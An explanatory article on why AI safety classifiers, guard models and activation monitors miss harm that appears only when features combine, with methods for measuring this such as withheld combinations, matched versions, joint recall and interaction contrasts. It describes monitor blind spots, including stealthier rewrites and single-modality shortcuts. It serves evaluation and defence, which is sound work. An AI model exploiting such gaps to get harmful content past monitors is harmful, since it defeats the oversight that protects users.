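# When safety classifiers recognise each feature but miss the combination

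## What it means for a detector to fail on a combination of features

A safety detector is a learned classifier that flags the inputs, outputs or internal states of an AI system. Engineers tend to call it a "filter" when it blocks content and a "monitor" when it checks a system as it runs. Many detectors are guard models, which are language or vision-language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) lists Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma among the guard models for text, and Llama Guard 3 Vision and Llama Guard 4 among those that also accept images. Other detectors are probes, which are small classifiers that take another model's internal activations as input while that model's weights stay fixed.

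A feature is a property of an input that is relevant to its safety label, such as "contains a threat" or "demands payment". A conjunction is two or more features in the same input. A detector that handles each feature well on its own can still misclassify an input that combines them, and a developer who tests one feature at a time will miss this failure.

Extortion makes a good example. Take the message "Pay me $500 by Friday or I'll tell your employer what you did." The threat on its own might come from a wronged colleague, and many moderators would let it through. The demand on its own is the sort of thing landlords write. Put together they are extortion, and the law treats the pair in much the same way. Section 873 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it an offence to demand or receive money "under a threat of informing" against a violation of federal law, with a penalty of up to a year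 in prison, although reporting a crime is ordinarily lawful and so is asking for money. (Threats of violence fit the example badly, since any sensible policy bans them whether or not money comes into it.)

### Four cells and three tasks

Two yes-or-no features, such as a threat and a payment demand, divide all possible messages into four cells: neither feature, the threat alone, the payment demand alone, and both. Each further feature doubles the number of cells. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that checks a language model's activations for 23 features, including threats and payment tools, which gives more than eight million cells. Most of those will never occur. Rozenfeld and colleagues do not try to collect training examples for every cell, which would be impossible.

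People use "detecting a combination" for at least three different tasks, and the correct answer in the last cell depends on which one they mean.

| Cell | Each feature has its own label (threat / payment demand) | Harm exists only in the conjunction (threat, payment demand) | Second feature reverses the verdict (slur, condemnation of it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no / no | safe | safe |
| First only | yes / no | safe | unsafe |
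| Second only | no / yes | safe | safe |
| Both | yes / yes | unsafe | safe |

When each feature has its own label, a threat detector and a payment detector must both still fire on the extortion message. Rozenfeld and colleagues train their monitor for this task on short texts, each meant to isolate one feature and labelled only for that feature. But one sample sentence from the threat set, "You will regret this unless you pay me", also asks for money and is labelled only as a threat. They report that the monitor nevertheless recognises overlapping features. In 54% of the malicious dialogues it detected, some tokens (words or pieces of words) had several features active at once. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because GPT-4.1 wrote the test dialogues and the percentage covers only those the monitor caught. It therefore doesn't measure how often an overlap caused a miss.

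Extortion belongs to the second task, where only the combination is harmful. Its policy must forbid the two features together but permit the payment demand alone. The clearest measurements come from pairs of images and texts. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,187 such pairs and had people rate the image alone, the text alone and the pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. One pair joins a harmless photograph of a rooftop to the line "I've always wondered what falling feels like", and together they suggest an intent to self-harm. General-purpose vision-language models, prompted to act as classifiers, scored about 90% when the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe. When only the pair was unsafe, they scored between roughly 20% and 55%, depending on the model.

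Failure to combine features explains only part of that drop. Palaskar and colleagues found that in 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had classified both the image and the text correctly. In the remaining errors, about two thirds, it had also misjudged the image, the text, or both.

The third task, by contrast, is to pass a post that is safe as a whole despite containing something that would normally make it unsafe, such as a slur quoted in order to condemn it. Palaskar and colleagues found that models consistently misclassified safe and borderline pairs when one part was unsafe, for example when somebody asked an educational question about a disturbing historical image. When they changed Gemini 1.5's instructions to reduce excessive caution, its refusals on borderline content fell from 62.4% to 10.4%, but its refusals on unsafe content also fell, from 90.8% to 53.9%. A detector's flags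 may behave differently from a chatbot's refusals, though loosening a detector's threshold presumably involves a similar trade-off.

A developer who mixes up these tasks will pick the wrong fix. Flagging every threat would catch the extortion message, but it would also block the wronged colleague. Training on harmful combinations can cause false alarms too. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) describes MiShield, a model for sets of images that are harmless individually but harmful together. It reached 91.11% accuracy on a dataset that its developers had partly generated. Its remaining errors included both reading harm into innocent details and finding innocent explanations for harmful combinations.

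### Compositional shift

The cleanest version of the problem arises when one cell is empty in training. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, give a formal definition of this case, which they call compositional shift. Let x be an input and let z = (z₁, …, zₘ) list the values of its m features. The training data follow a distribution p(x, z) = p(z) p(x|z), and the data in use follow q(x, z) = q(z) q(x|z). Write Z_train and Z_test for the sets of combinations that occur in training and in use, and Z× for every combination that one could assemble from individual values seen in training. A compositional shift satisfies two conditions:

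1. p(x|z) = q(x|z) for every z in Z×.
2. Z_test is not contained in Z_train, but it is contained in Z×.

The first condition means that inputs with given features look the same in use as they would have looked in training. The second means that some combination is new, although each value in it appeared in training. Mahajan and colleagues illustrate this with Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the class is waterbird or landbird and the background is water or land. The training set has waterbirds on water and landbirds on both backgrounds, and waterbirds on land appear only at test time. In the extortion example, the training set would contain ordinary messages, bare threats and bare payment demands, and messages combining a threat with a payment demand would appear only after deployment. The composition gap measures how far a detector's recall on such messages departs from what its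 performance on each feature alone would predict.

How much a classifier can learn about the empty cell from the three filled ones depends on the task. If each feature has its own label, the definitions determine the answer, so a message with a threat and a demand should get a yes for both. If only the combination is harmful, every training example is safe. A classifier that always answers "safe" fits this data perfectly, but so does one that would flag extortion, and more data from the same three cells cannot distinguish them. Someone has to supply the missing information, either as a written rule or as examples of extortion. For the quoted slur, the training data are misleading because every slur in them is unsafe.

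A related difficulty arises even when the developer labels the cells. Mahajan and colleagues point out that a classifier trained to predict which cell an input belongs to will give the missing cell a probability of zero if it fits the training data perfectly. Their remedy, the additive energy classifier, learns a separate term for each feature. They also distinguish their problem from the more common one in which every cell occurs but some are rare. A trainer who has twenty extortion messages can give them extra weight, which is impossible when there are none.

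Three other kinds of failure look similar. In the first, the detector meets a feature that was absent from its training data. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, write this as p_train(yᵃ = v) = 0 while p_test(yᵃ = v) > 0, where yᵃ is an attribute and v is one of its values. In their example, a model learns to recognise shapes without seeing any red ones and is then tested on red shapes. Similarly, if a detector's training data contained no threats, its failure to flag an extortion message would not show whether it can detect combinations.

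Correlation between features in training is a different problem from a missing combination. Wiles and colleagues describe a dataset in which colour and shape are correlated, so a model meant to predict shape can rely on colour, then fails when colour no longer predicts shape. If most threats in a training set came with payment demands, a threat detector might respond largely to talk of money. Such a cue is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in training but not in the combinations that come later. This can happen even when all four combinations of threat and payment demand, including the absence of either or both, appear in training. The two problems overlap because if threats and payment demands both occur in training but never together, the presence of one rules out the other, which is itself a correlation.

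Inputs optimised to deceive the detector break the first condition of the definition. The features and even their combination may be familiar, but the attacker has changed how they look. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested one version of this by having a language model rewrite conversations to make them stealthier. Real extortion probably involves both new combinations and disguise, since extortionists have reasons to phrase threats indirectly. Compositional shift is a useful idealisation because it separates the effect of the new combination from the effect of disguise.

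### Attributes and objects

The problem has a longer history in image recognition than in AI safety. In *Attributes as Operators*, Nagarajan and Grauman (2018) asked whether a system that has seen a sliced orange, a sliced banana and a rotten banana can recognise a rotten orange. They cite work from 2014 and 2017 on unseen pairs of attributes and objects. One of their tests used photographs of shoes, with 83 pairs of material and shoe type for training and 33 new pairs for testing. A simple baseline trained one classifier for materials and another for shoe types, then multiplied their probabilities. It got 49.9% right when only the new pairs were allowed as answers, but 4.8% when the familiar pairs were allowed as well, so a familiar pair usually outscored the correct one. Nagarajan and Grauman's own model represented each object as a vector and each attribute as a matrix that transforms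 it. It got 33.2% with only the new pairs allowed, which was worse than the baseline, and 23.4% with the familiar pairs included, which was better.

Atzmon, Kreuk and colleagues (2020), in *A causal view of compositional zero-shot recognition*, gave two reasons why models fail on new combinations. If every cauliflower in the training set is white, a model can learn to rely on whiteness to recognise cauliflowers, and then miss a purple one. And the label "white cauliflower" doesn't specify which of a picture's visual properties belong to the whiteness and which to the cauliflower, so a model can easily entangle the two. They tested this on synthetic images of three shapes in eight colours, and held back half of the pairs. Separate classifiers for colour and shape scored 85% on the familiar pairs and 19% on the new ones. A training penalty that pushed the two internal representations towards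 statistical independence raised the second figure to 38% and lowered the first by three points. Atzmon and colleagues also checked the labels of MIT-States, the other dataset in the 2018 paper, and found that only 32% of human raters picked the official attribute as their first choice, so results on that dataset deserve little weight. Their theory assumes that attribute and object arise from distinct, stable processes, and they concede that language often violates this. White wine is yellow, for example, and a small bear is larger than a large bird. "Pay me by Friday" may be a similar case, since it means something different in an invoice than it does after a threat.

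### Where a detector can lose the conjunction

A classifier can miss an extortion message because of failures at several stages, the earliest of which is training. The training data may contain threats and payment demands but no messages that combine them. Even if the data include a few such messages, the classifier may not learn to detect them, because it is trained to minimise average error, and mistakes on a rare combination raise that average very little.

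A detector can also fail because of the model's internal representation, the vector of activations it computes for the input. The model may encode threats and demands so that the presence of one changes how the other is encoded. A probe trained on that vector may also be too simple to compute the required verdict, even if the representation keeps the features separate.

Some systems classify by applying an explicit rule to the outputs of separate detectors. In *GAVEL*, for instance, the rule for tax scams requires both a threat and the topic of taxation, so it doesn't trigger if either one is missed.

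Finally, the evidence may be in separate parts of the input. The threat may be in a photograph and the demand in its caption, or the two may be ten conversation turns apart. A model can then rely on one part and ignore the other. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) warn in *CSR-Bench* that the safety behaviour of multimodal models can depend on such single-modality shortcuts. Some developers exclude part of this problem from their classifier's scope. *KidsNanny* (2026), a paper on moderation for children, quotes the developers of the image guard ShieldGemma 2 as excluding "unsafe content that emerges pragmatically from the interplay of different modalities" within one image, such as a harmless picture made unsafe by the words printed on it.

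## How failures on combinations are measured

Developers can test a detector on combinations in two basic ways. They can leave a combination out of the training data and then test the detector on it, which shows whether it can handle a combination that is new to it. Or they can give a finished detector matched versions of the same input, with both features present, only one of them, or neither, to see whether it responds to the combination or just to one of the parts.

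### Withholding combinations from training

Suppose a developer has one detector for threats and another for payment demands. A withholding test goes like this:

1. Label every message in the data for both features.
2. Set aside all the messages that contain both.
3. Train the two detectors on the other three cells, keeping back some messages from each cell.
4. Compare the results on the set-aside messages with the results on the messages kept back.
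5. Train a second pair of detectors on the same number of messages, this time with some of the extortion messages included, and test it on the rest of them.

The last step matters because extortion messages may be inherently hard to detect. If the second pair of detectors also fails on them, the missing cell probably wasn't the main cause of the first pair's failures.

This design requires control over training, which a company that licenses a guard model doesn't have. It also suits only features that have their own labels, because the training data would contain no examples of harm that exists only in the combination.

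With three or more features, the developer must decide how much to withhold from training. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) controls this with a number c, the minimum number of feature values that a test input shares with its closest training example. Suppose the features are a threat, a payment demand and a deadline. At c = 2, training lacks only the messages with all three. At c = 1, it lacks every message with two or more, so the detectors see each feature only in isolation. At c = 0, it lacks the features themselves, and at c = 3 it lacks nothing.

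Some earlier evaluations withheld one pair of features at a time and trained a new model for each pair. With the 23 features of the *GAVEL* monitor, that would mean 253 training runs per model. Camposampiero and colleagues withhold all combinations at once, so each model needs only one run. Their procedure checks every group of c + 1 features and removes an example from training if all its values in a group reach their preset thresholds. For instance, with thresholds of 2 and 1 on the first two features, an example with values (2, 4, 0) goes into the test set and one with (1, 3, 2) stays in training.

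The price is a smaller and less varied training set. Accuracy on the withheld combinations was 11.6% lower on average than in the pair-by-pair tests, which the researchers put down partly to excluding 40% of the data instead of 10%. (Elsewhere they say that they excluded about 60% of attribute pairs and that the split sizes mirror this, so the exact amount is unclear.)

They used the procedure in more than 5,000 training runs on six image datasets, five of them synthetic and one made of photographs of a robot arm holding simple objects. The models ranged from basic networks to modern vision transformers, and an answer counted as correct only if every attribute was right. Almost every model was perfect when nothing was withheld, and none generalised properly when attribute values themselves were missing. Between these extremes, accuracy mostly rose with c. On two of the datasets, most models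 scored close to 100% when c was above 1 but did poorly at c = 1.

Requiring every attribute to be right can exaggerate a failure. A model that gets each of five attributes right 95% of the time would get all five right only 77% of the time, even if it had no trouble combining them. This matters little here because the same models were nearly perfect on familiar combinations.

Models pretrained on a large image collection generally did worse than models trained from scratch, and training for up to 240 times as many steps made little difference. But giving each attribute its own network helped, and the researchers' Attribute Invariant Networks are a more efficient version of that idea.

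This evidence all comes from pictures of simple objects with exact labels, not from safety detectors. Still, it is a good reason to distrust a claim that a detector "generalises to unseen combinations" when the developer doesn't say how unfamiliar those combinations were. A detector that has seen every pair of features may handle a new triple by recognising a familiar pair inside it.

### Matched versions of the same input

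The second design needs no access to training. For each harmful combination, the tester writes versions with one feature removed and a version with both removed. The table shows one set and what a detector would do if it reacted only to threats.

| Version | Message | Correct verdict | Threat-only detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | "Pay me $500 by Friday or I'll tell your employer what you did." | unsafe | unsafe |
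| Threat | "I'll tell your employer what you did." | safe | unsafe |
| Payment demand | "Pay me $500 by Friday." | safe | safe |
| Neither | "I'll see you on Friday." | safe | safe |

On a test set of extortion messages and ordinary chat, this detector would score 100%. If the tester adds the two single-feature versions in equal numbers, its score drops to 75%, and all of its errors are on bare threats. Since 75% might still look respectable, the tester should report the score for each cell separately.

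Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) found this kind of shortcut in a safety probe on a vision-language model. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, they trained the probe on the activations of Qwen3.5-9B to classify image-text pairs as harmless, explicitly toxic or implicitly toxic. It classified about 88% of them correctly. On implicitly toxic pairs, it gave the implicit class an average probability of 0.812 with the image and 0.824 without it. The probe was evidently relying on the text, but its accuracy did not reveal this.

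Replacing a feature with a matched, harmless version makes a fairer comparison than deleting it. If an image is deleted, for example, the model may respond oddly because inputs with a missing image are unusual.

### What joint recall to expect

If each feature has its own detector, the single-feature results give a prediction for the joint messages. Let r₁ be the threat detector's recall on messages that contain only a threat, meaning the share of them it flags, and let r₂ be the payment detector's recall on bare payment demands. Joint recall is the share of joint messages on which both detectors fire:

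R = (joint messages flagged by both detectors) / (all joint messages)

Suppose that each detector works as well on joint messages as on single-feature ones, and that whether one detector misses a message has no bearing on whether the other does. Then the expected joint recall is r₁ · r₂, and the composition gap is R − r₁ · r₂. If the misses aren't independent, joint recall can still only lie between two bounds:

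max(0, r₁ + r₂ − 1) ≤ R ≤ min(r₁, r₂)

Joint recall reaches the upper bound when the weaker detector misses everything that the stronger one misses. It falls to the lower bound when the two detectors never miss the same message or, if they are very poor, never both fire on the same message. Dependence between the detectors can raise or lower joint recall. For example, two detectors that miss the same badly spelled messages have a higher joint recall than two that miss different ones.

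A threat detector might have a recall of 95% and a payment detector a recall of 94%. On messages that contain both features, the threat detector might fire on 90%, the payment detector on 80%, and both on 70%.

| Joint recall | Calculation | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from single-feature messages | 0.95 × 0.94 | 0.893 | |
| Predicted from each detector's rate on joint messages | 0.90 × 0.80 | 0.720 | 0.173 |
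| Observed | | 0.700 | 0.020 |

The composition gap is about −19 points. About 17 of those points are lost because each feature interferes with the other's detector, and only 2 because the errors are dependent. The bounds support this diagnosis, since with recalls of 0.95 and 0.94, dependence alone could not push joint recall below 0.89. Most of the loss comes from the payment detector, whose recall falls from 0.94 to 0.80 when a threat is present, so the developer should start there.

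With 200 joint messages, the 95% interval around 0.70 is about ±6 points, since 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.064. If each single-feature set also has 200 messages, the uncertainty on the gap is about ±8 points, so a gap of 19 points is much too large to be explained by sampling error.

The 2-point loss, from the 0.72 expected under independence to the measured 0.70, probably reflects a real but small dependence between the detectors' misses. The ±6-point margin doesn't apply to this difference, because both figures come from the same 200 messages. If the misses were independent, both detectors would miss about four of the messages (0.10 × 0.20 × 200). In this example they never miss the same one, because 0.70 is the lowest joint recall possible with rates of 0.90 and 0.80. Under independence, the chance of that is just under 1%. A developer can check this only by recording both verdicts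 for each message. Measuring joint recall itself to within ±2 points would take about 2,000 messages.

A high firing rate on joint messages can also be misleading. If the threat detector fires on 30% of payment demands that contain no threat, some of its hits on extortion messages probably have nothing to do with the threat. These false alarms show up in the payment-only cell.

### The interaction contrast

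The product rule doesn't work for a guard model that gives each message a single score for harm. A bare payment demand is safe, so there is no recall on it to multiply. The tester can compare the average scores in the four cells instead. Write s₁₁ for the score with both features, s₁₀ and s₀₁ for the scores with only the first or only the second, and s₀₀ for the score with neither. The interaction contrast is:

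s₁₁ − s₁₀ − s₀₁ + s₀₀

The contrast is the part of the joint score that remains after subtracting the separate effects of the two features. A detector that gives extortion a score of 1 and everything else 0 has a contrast of 1. A detector that gives every threat a score of 1 and everything else 0 has a contrast of 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0.

But the contrast can't replace the four scores. A detector that flags any message with either feature has a contrast of −1. So does one that correctly flags a slur on its own and allows a slur quoted to condemn it.

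The contrast also depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose a detector gives probabilities of 0.01 with neither feature, 0.10 with either one alone, and 0.55 with both. On the probability scale, the contrast is 0.55 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.36, which looks like a strong interaction. Many classifiers, however, add up evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and convert the sum to a probability at the end. On the log-odds scale, the contrast is exactly zero because the detector adds the two features' contributions. Testers should choose the scale in advance and report it.

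Park and colleagues apply much the same subtraction to a model's activations. They subtract the vectors for the image alone and the text alone from the activation vector for an image-text pair, then add the average vector for benign pairs. That average stands in for an input with neither feature, so the result only approximates the interaction. For LlavaGuard, a guard model for images and text, a probe trained on this remainder gave implicit toxicity an average probability of 0.862 on full pairs and 0.017 when the image was missing. An ordinary probe on the same model still gave 0.870 without the image. The subtraction had much less effect on Qwen3.5, where the corresponding figures were 0.691 and 0.716.

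*Gender Shades* (2018), an audit of commercial face analysis by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known case of averages hiding errors on combinations of features. It tested three systems that classified faces as male or female, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. One system, Face++, misclassified 10.0% of the faces overall.

| Face++ error rate | Men | Women |
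|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 0.8% | 6.0% |
| Darker skin | 0.7% | 34.5% |

The interaction contrast for these errors is 34.5 − 0.7 − 6.0 + 0.8 = 28.6 points. Analysing one feature at a time would have revealed part of the problem, since the error rate was 21.3% for women and 16.5% for people with darker skin. But readers couldn't tell from either figure that the system misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women, or that it was nearly perfect on darker-skinned men. Its worst-group accuracy was 65.5%, against an average of 90.0%. The audit didn't establish the cause of this disparity because the companies' training data weren't public.

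### Too many cells to test

Gender Shades had four cells. Ten yes-or-no features already give 1,024, so a tester has to choose.

Software engineers have a similar problem when they test programs with many settings. Rick Kuhn, Raghu Kacker and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed combinatorial testing for this. In the failure reports they studied, one or two settings were enough to trigger most faults, and no fault required more than six. It therefore makes sense to test every pair or triple of settings instead of every complete combination. Each test covers many pairs or triples at once, so few tests are needed. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 complete combinations, but 13 tests include every possible setting of every three switches.

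In principle, the savings are even larger for a detector like *GAVEL*. Its 23 features form 253 pairs with four cells each, and eight inputs could cover all 1,012 cases. But a typical input would have about half of the features, and real messages are unlikely to contain eleven kinds of harmful content. If the detector flagged such an input, the tester wouldn't know which features were responsible. Detectors also make errors at some rate, so testing each case with a single input gives little evidence of how well the detector handles it.

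A more realistic plan is to write a separate set of messages for each pair. At 200 messages per pair, that comes to 50,600, which is expensive but possible. Covering all 1,771 triples would take 354,200. A developer will probably test pairs fairly broadly and test only the triples that the safety policy names. NIST's findings concern faults in conventional software and may not carry over to learned detectors, which might well have more failures that depend on many features at once.

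### Hateful Memes

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) made matched versions a standard idea in content moderation. Its benchmark contains 10,000 internet memes, each a picture with a caption, labelled as hateful or not. The paper's illustration, which is milder than the real data, puts the caption "love the way you smell today" on a picture of a skunk.

For each hateful meme, annotators tried to make a "benign confounder" by changing the picture or caption as little as possible to make the meme harmless. For the skunk meme, they could replace the skunk with roses or change the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell". This also helped identify memes whose picture or caption was hateful on its own. If no new caption could make a meme harmless, the picture itself was hateful.

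In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only when the picture and caption are combined, and another 10% have a picture or caption that is hateful on its own. Another 20% are hateful memes made harmless by changing the picture, 20% are hateful memes made harmless by changing the caption, and the last 10% are unrelated harmless memes. Random guessing would get 50% right. A classifier given only the captions got 62.8% right, and classifiers given only the pictures got between 52% and 53%. Averaging the scores of a caption model and a picture model gave 63.2%, barely better than the captions alone. The best model that processed the picture and caption together got 69.5%, while human annotators got 84.7%.

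Models have since come close to the human figure. *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.5% accuracy for a fine-tuned model with seven billion parameters. But this doesn't establish that the model combines picture and caption as well as people do. A hypothetical classifier that saw only captions, but could identify every caption used in a hateful meme, would score about 80%. Its only errors would be on the 20% of test memes that keep a hateful meme's caption and change the picture. It would wrongly flag all of these, which make up 40% of the harmless memes. Published caption-only baselines score far lower, but separate results for the confounders are still needed to settle the question.

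Part of the recent progress comes from better background knowledge. When Xu and colleagues trained their model only to give the right label, it scored 75.6%. Teaching it relevant facts from Wikipedia first raised the score to 81.9%, and extra training on uncertain cases accounted for the rest of the gain. Without such facts, a model can process both the picture and the caption but miss the historical reference that connects them.

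Comparing scores from different papers is risky. *MemeTAG* (2026) reports 74.1% for its own model and 68.3% for an older method, HateCLIPper. *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025) reports 76.1% for HateCLIPper and 82.1% for its own best model. That model's accuracy fell to 69.3% when it was trained on a collection of COVID-19 memes, even though it could look up labelled examples from Hateful Memes while classifying. Some of that drop may reflect different definitions of harm, but the higher score evidently depends a good deal on training with Hateful Memes.

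### Other explanations for a gap

A composition gap can appear for reasons that have nothing to do with combining features. The simplest is length, because an extortion message is usually longer than a bare threat and some detectors get worse as messages get longer. Length was the cause if the gap disappears when the tester adds neutral text to the single-feature versions, for example by changing "Pay me $500 by Friday" to "Pay me $500 by Friday. I'll be in the office until six."

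Inputs that combine features may also be rarer or stranger than those with only one. A detector might miss a message that combines a threat with tax advice because the message is odd, and it might do just as badly on equally odd messages with one feature. Including some of those single-feature messages in the test would show whether the oddness or the combination causes the failures.

A detector may also be responding to differences in style if language models wrote the joint examples and people wrote the single-feature messages. Language models write many of the joint examples in safety research, including the test dialogues for *GAVEL*. In *Text or Image?* (2024), researchers made 100 harmless confounders by swapping the famous person in a meme by hand or by using a text-generation tool to alter the caption. Such edits can leave traces too, so producing all four versions by the same process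 is safer.

Choosing test examples because one model got them wrong can distort comparisons between models. According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), a later version of the Hateful Memes dataset added confounders that a model called VisualBERT had misclassified. VisualBERT is bound to do badly on these, and models similar to it may do worse than less similar ones.

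Wrong labels for the individual features are harder to deal with. Suppose 5% of the messages labelled as threats aren't threats, and likewise for payment demands. Perfect detectors would then appear to have recalls of 0.95 each and a joint recall of about 0.90. The predicted joint recall would also be about 0.90, so there would be no composition gap. But labels that are less accurate on joint messages than on single-feature messages could create a false gap. This is plausible because annotators have more to keep track of in joint messages. Checking a sample from every cell by hand, one feature at a time, would reveal the problem.

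Hateful Memes has only one yes-or-no label for each meme. *Beyond Hate* (2026) accepts this for a technical benchmark but argues that real moderation needs finer distinctions. Kiela and colleagues describe agreement among the Hateful Memes annotators as moderate, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 68.4 out of 100. Small differences between models that score close to humans therefore mean little.

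Finally, copies of test examples can slip into the training data and hide a real gap. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) found many duplicates across the training, validation and test sets of Harm-P, a collection of memes about US politics, and notes that some evaluations had overlooked them. Matched versions make this more likely because they are near-copies by design, so all versions of a message should go into the same split. Such a precaution can lower scores sharply. Park and colleagues' ordinary probe on LlavaGuard scored 91.3% when they divided the examples at random, but 33.4% when they held out whole groups of examples, which is about what guessing among three classes would give.

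## Which combinations the training data contains

Training minimises a classifier's average error, and mistakes on a rare combination of features raise that average very little. Suppose a developer trains a threat detector on 10,000 messages, and almost all the threats come from extortion cases. The table shows how many errors the detector would make under each of three rules it might learn.

| Messages | Number | Flag threats | Flag threats that come with a payment demand | Flag payment demands |
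|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 980 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat only | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Payment demand only | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Neither | 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

A detector that requires a payment demand misses every bare threat, and one that looks only for payment demands ignores threats. Both score very well on average. Without the ten bare threats, nothing in the data would distinguish "threat and payment demand" from "threat", and the rule the detector learned would depend on which was easier to learn. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, cite earlier work showing that neural networks tend to favour simple cues over complex ones. Talk of money is probably easier to detect than a veiled threat.

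An empty joint cell has the reverse effect, making talk of money evidence against a threat. *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) describes the same problem in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The training set had blond men and non-blond people of both sexes, but no blond women. In results the paper takes from Mahajan and colleagues, an ordinary classifier for blond hair scored 87.0% overall and 4.0% in its worst cell.

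### More images or more combinations

The main finding of Uselis and colleagues is that more data will help only if the new examples contain new combinations. They varied the number of combinations separately from the number of images. They took two features, such as digit and colour, with n values each, and let each value appear in training with only k values of the other. With ten digits, ten colours and k = 4, each digit appears in four colours and each colour on four digits, so training covers 40 of the 100 combinations and leaves 60 for testing. More images of the same 40 combinations can be added by varying other features, such as position or background.

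They trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, from scratch on five datasets of synthetic or artificially coloured images, and repeated the main tests on photographs of real objects. The network had a separate output for each feature. For each test they kept the version of the network that did best on the unseen combinations, so their figures overstate how well it handles new ones.

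With three values per feature and k = 2, the networks were nearly perfect on familiar combinations. On unseen ones, accuracy at recognising digits fell by about 78%, to well below the 33% expected from random guessing. This suggests that the networks treated a colour they had not seen with a digit as evidence against that digit. In every dataset, though, accuracy on at least one feature fell by only 3% to 17%.

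More images of the same combinations made little difference. Increasing the training set from 7,500 to 30,000 images on two datasets, and to as many as 120,000 on two others, still left accuracy on unseen combinations 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. But this test used k = 1, so each digit came in only one colour, and no number of such images could teach a network which output should follow the digit and which the colour. A fairer test on the photographs used k = 2, and extra images didn't help there either.

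Training on more combinations greatly improved accuracy on unseen ones. On coloured digits, accuracy rose from 66.0% when training covered 40% of the grid to 95.1% when it covered 80%, with 60,000 training images in both cases. With a vision transformer instead, it rose from 71.0% to 94.5%. Across the datasets, networks did no better than chance when training covered less than a tenth of the grid. They mostly scored 60% to 80% at moderate coverage, and above 90% on most datasets once coverage passed three quarters.

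Uselis and colleagues also found that, at high coverage, a network's activation vector for an image was close to the sum of one vector for its first feature and another for its second. They prove that if the vectors add up exactly in this way, and the separate feature vectors are sufficiently distinct, a linear classifier needs to train on only two combinations per value to classify all the rest correctly. For ten digits and ten colours, that is 20 of the 100 combinations. But the networks developed this structure only after training on most of the grid, so anyone training from scratch still has to collect varied data.

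### What pretraining changes

Most safety detectors start from a pretrained model, which might already have the structure that the theorem requires. Uselis and colleagues tested this on four pretrained networks with fixed weights. They trained a small probe on each network's activations for some of the combinations and tested it on the others. The table shows the accuracy of a non-linear probe on unseen combinations in a dataset of abstract shapes.

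| Pretrained network | 25% of combinations in training | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on labelled photographs | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% |
| CLIP, trained on captioned images | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| DINO ResNet-50, trained on unlabelled images | 67% | 80% | 88% | 92% |
| DINO ViT-Large, trained on unlabelled images | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |

All four pretrained networks did better than the one trained from scratch, but they still needed varied combinations in the training data. Even the best one made six times as many errors at 25% coverage as at 93%. Pretraining helped more with some features than others. CLIP was strongest on colour and DINO on shape.

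Camposampiero and colleagues found that pretrained models generally did worse than models trained from scratch, so whether pretraining helps, and by how much, seems to depend on the setup. The "unseen" combinations were also new only to the probe, since the pretrained network's training data may have included some of them, though it won't have included them all. LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, has few or no examples of many plausible pairs, such as "melted apple".

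These percentages don't carry over to safety detectors. Two yes-or-no features have only four combinations, so training on three of them already counts as 75% coverage. The value of variety probably does carry over. A threat detector should be trained on threats in invoices, jokes, game chat and family quarrels, and in several languages, so that it doesn't learn to treat any of these settings as part of what makes something a threat.

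### Known harms in known languages

Language is a convenient feature for testing whether safety detectors miss combinations, because the same harm can occur in any language. Many of these tests descend from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021), a set of short written cases grouped by what they test, such as slurs used as attacks and slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. The four detectors in the original study classified only about 18% to 40% of the reclaimed slurs correctly, but handled harmless profanity almost perfectly. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) attribute the difference to training data, because benign text contains plenty of swearing but few reclaimed slurs. If they are right, the detectors failed on a combination that was rare in training, but the original study didn't vary the training data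 to check.

Sabadin and colleagues ran *HateCheck* and its multilingual successor on five open detectors in eleven languages. Three of the detectors were guard models released in 2025: two sizes of Qwen3Guard, whose developers report coverage of 119 languages, and PolyGuard, whose 17 training languages include all eleven. The table shows recall on implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults, and false alarms on harmless look-alikes, such as posts that quote hate to oppose it.

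| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B, recall | Qwen3Guard 8B, false alarms | PolyGuard, recall | PolyGuard, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.4% | 26.2% | 99.3% | 60.7% |
| German | 84.1% | 31.0% | 94.5% | 65.4% |
| Polish | 81.4% | 31.1% | 97.1% | 63.9% |
| Mandarin | 75.7% | 23.0% | 94.3% | 61.2% |
| Arabic | 36.6% | 28.7% | 84.1% | 69.0% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 22.9% | 19.9% | 60.0% | 56.7% |

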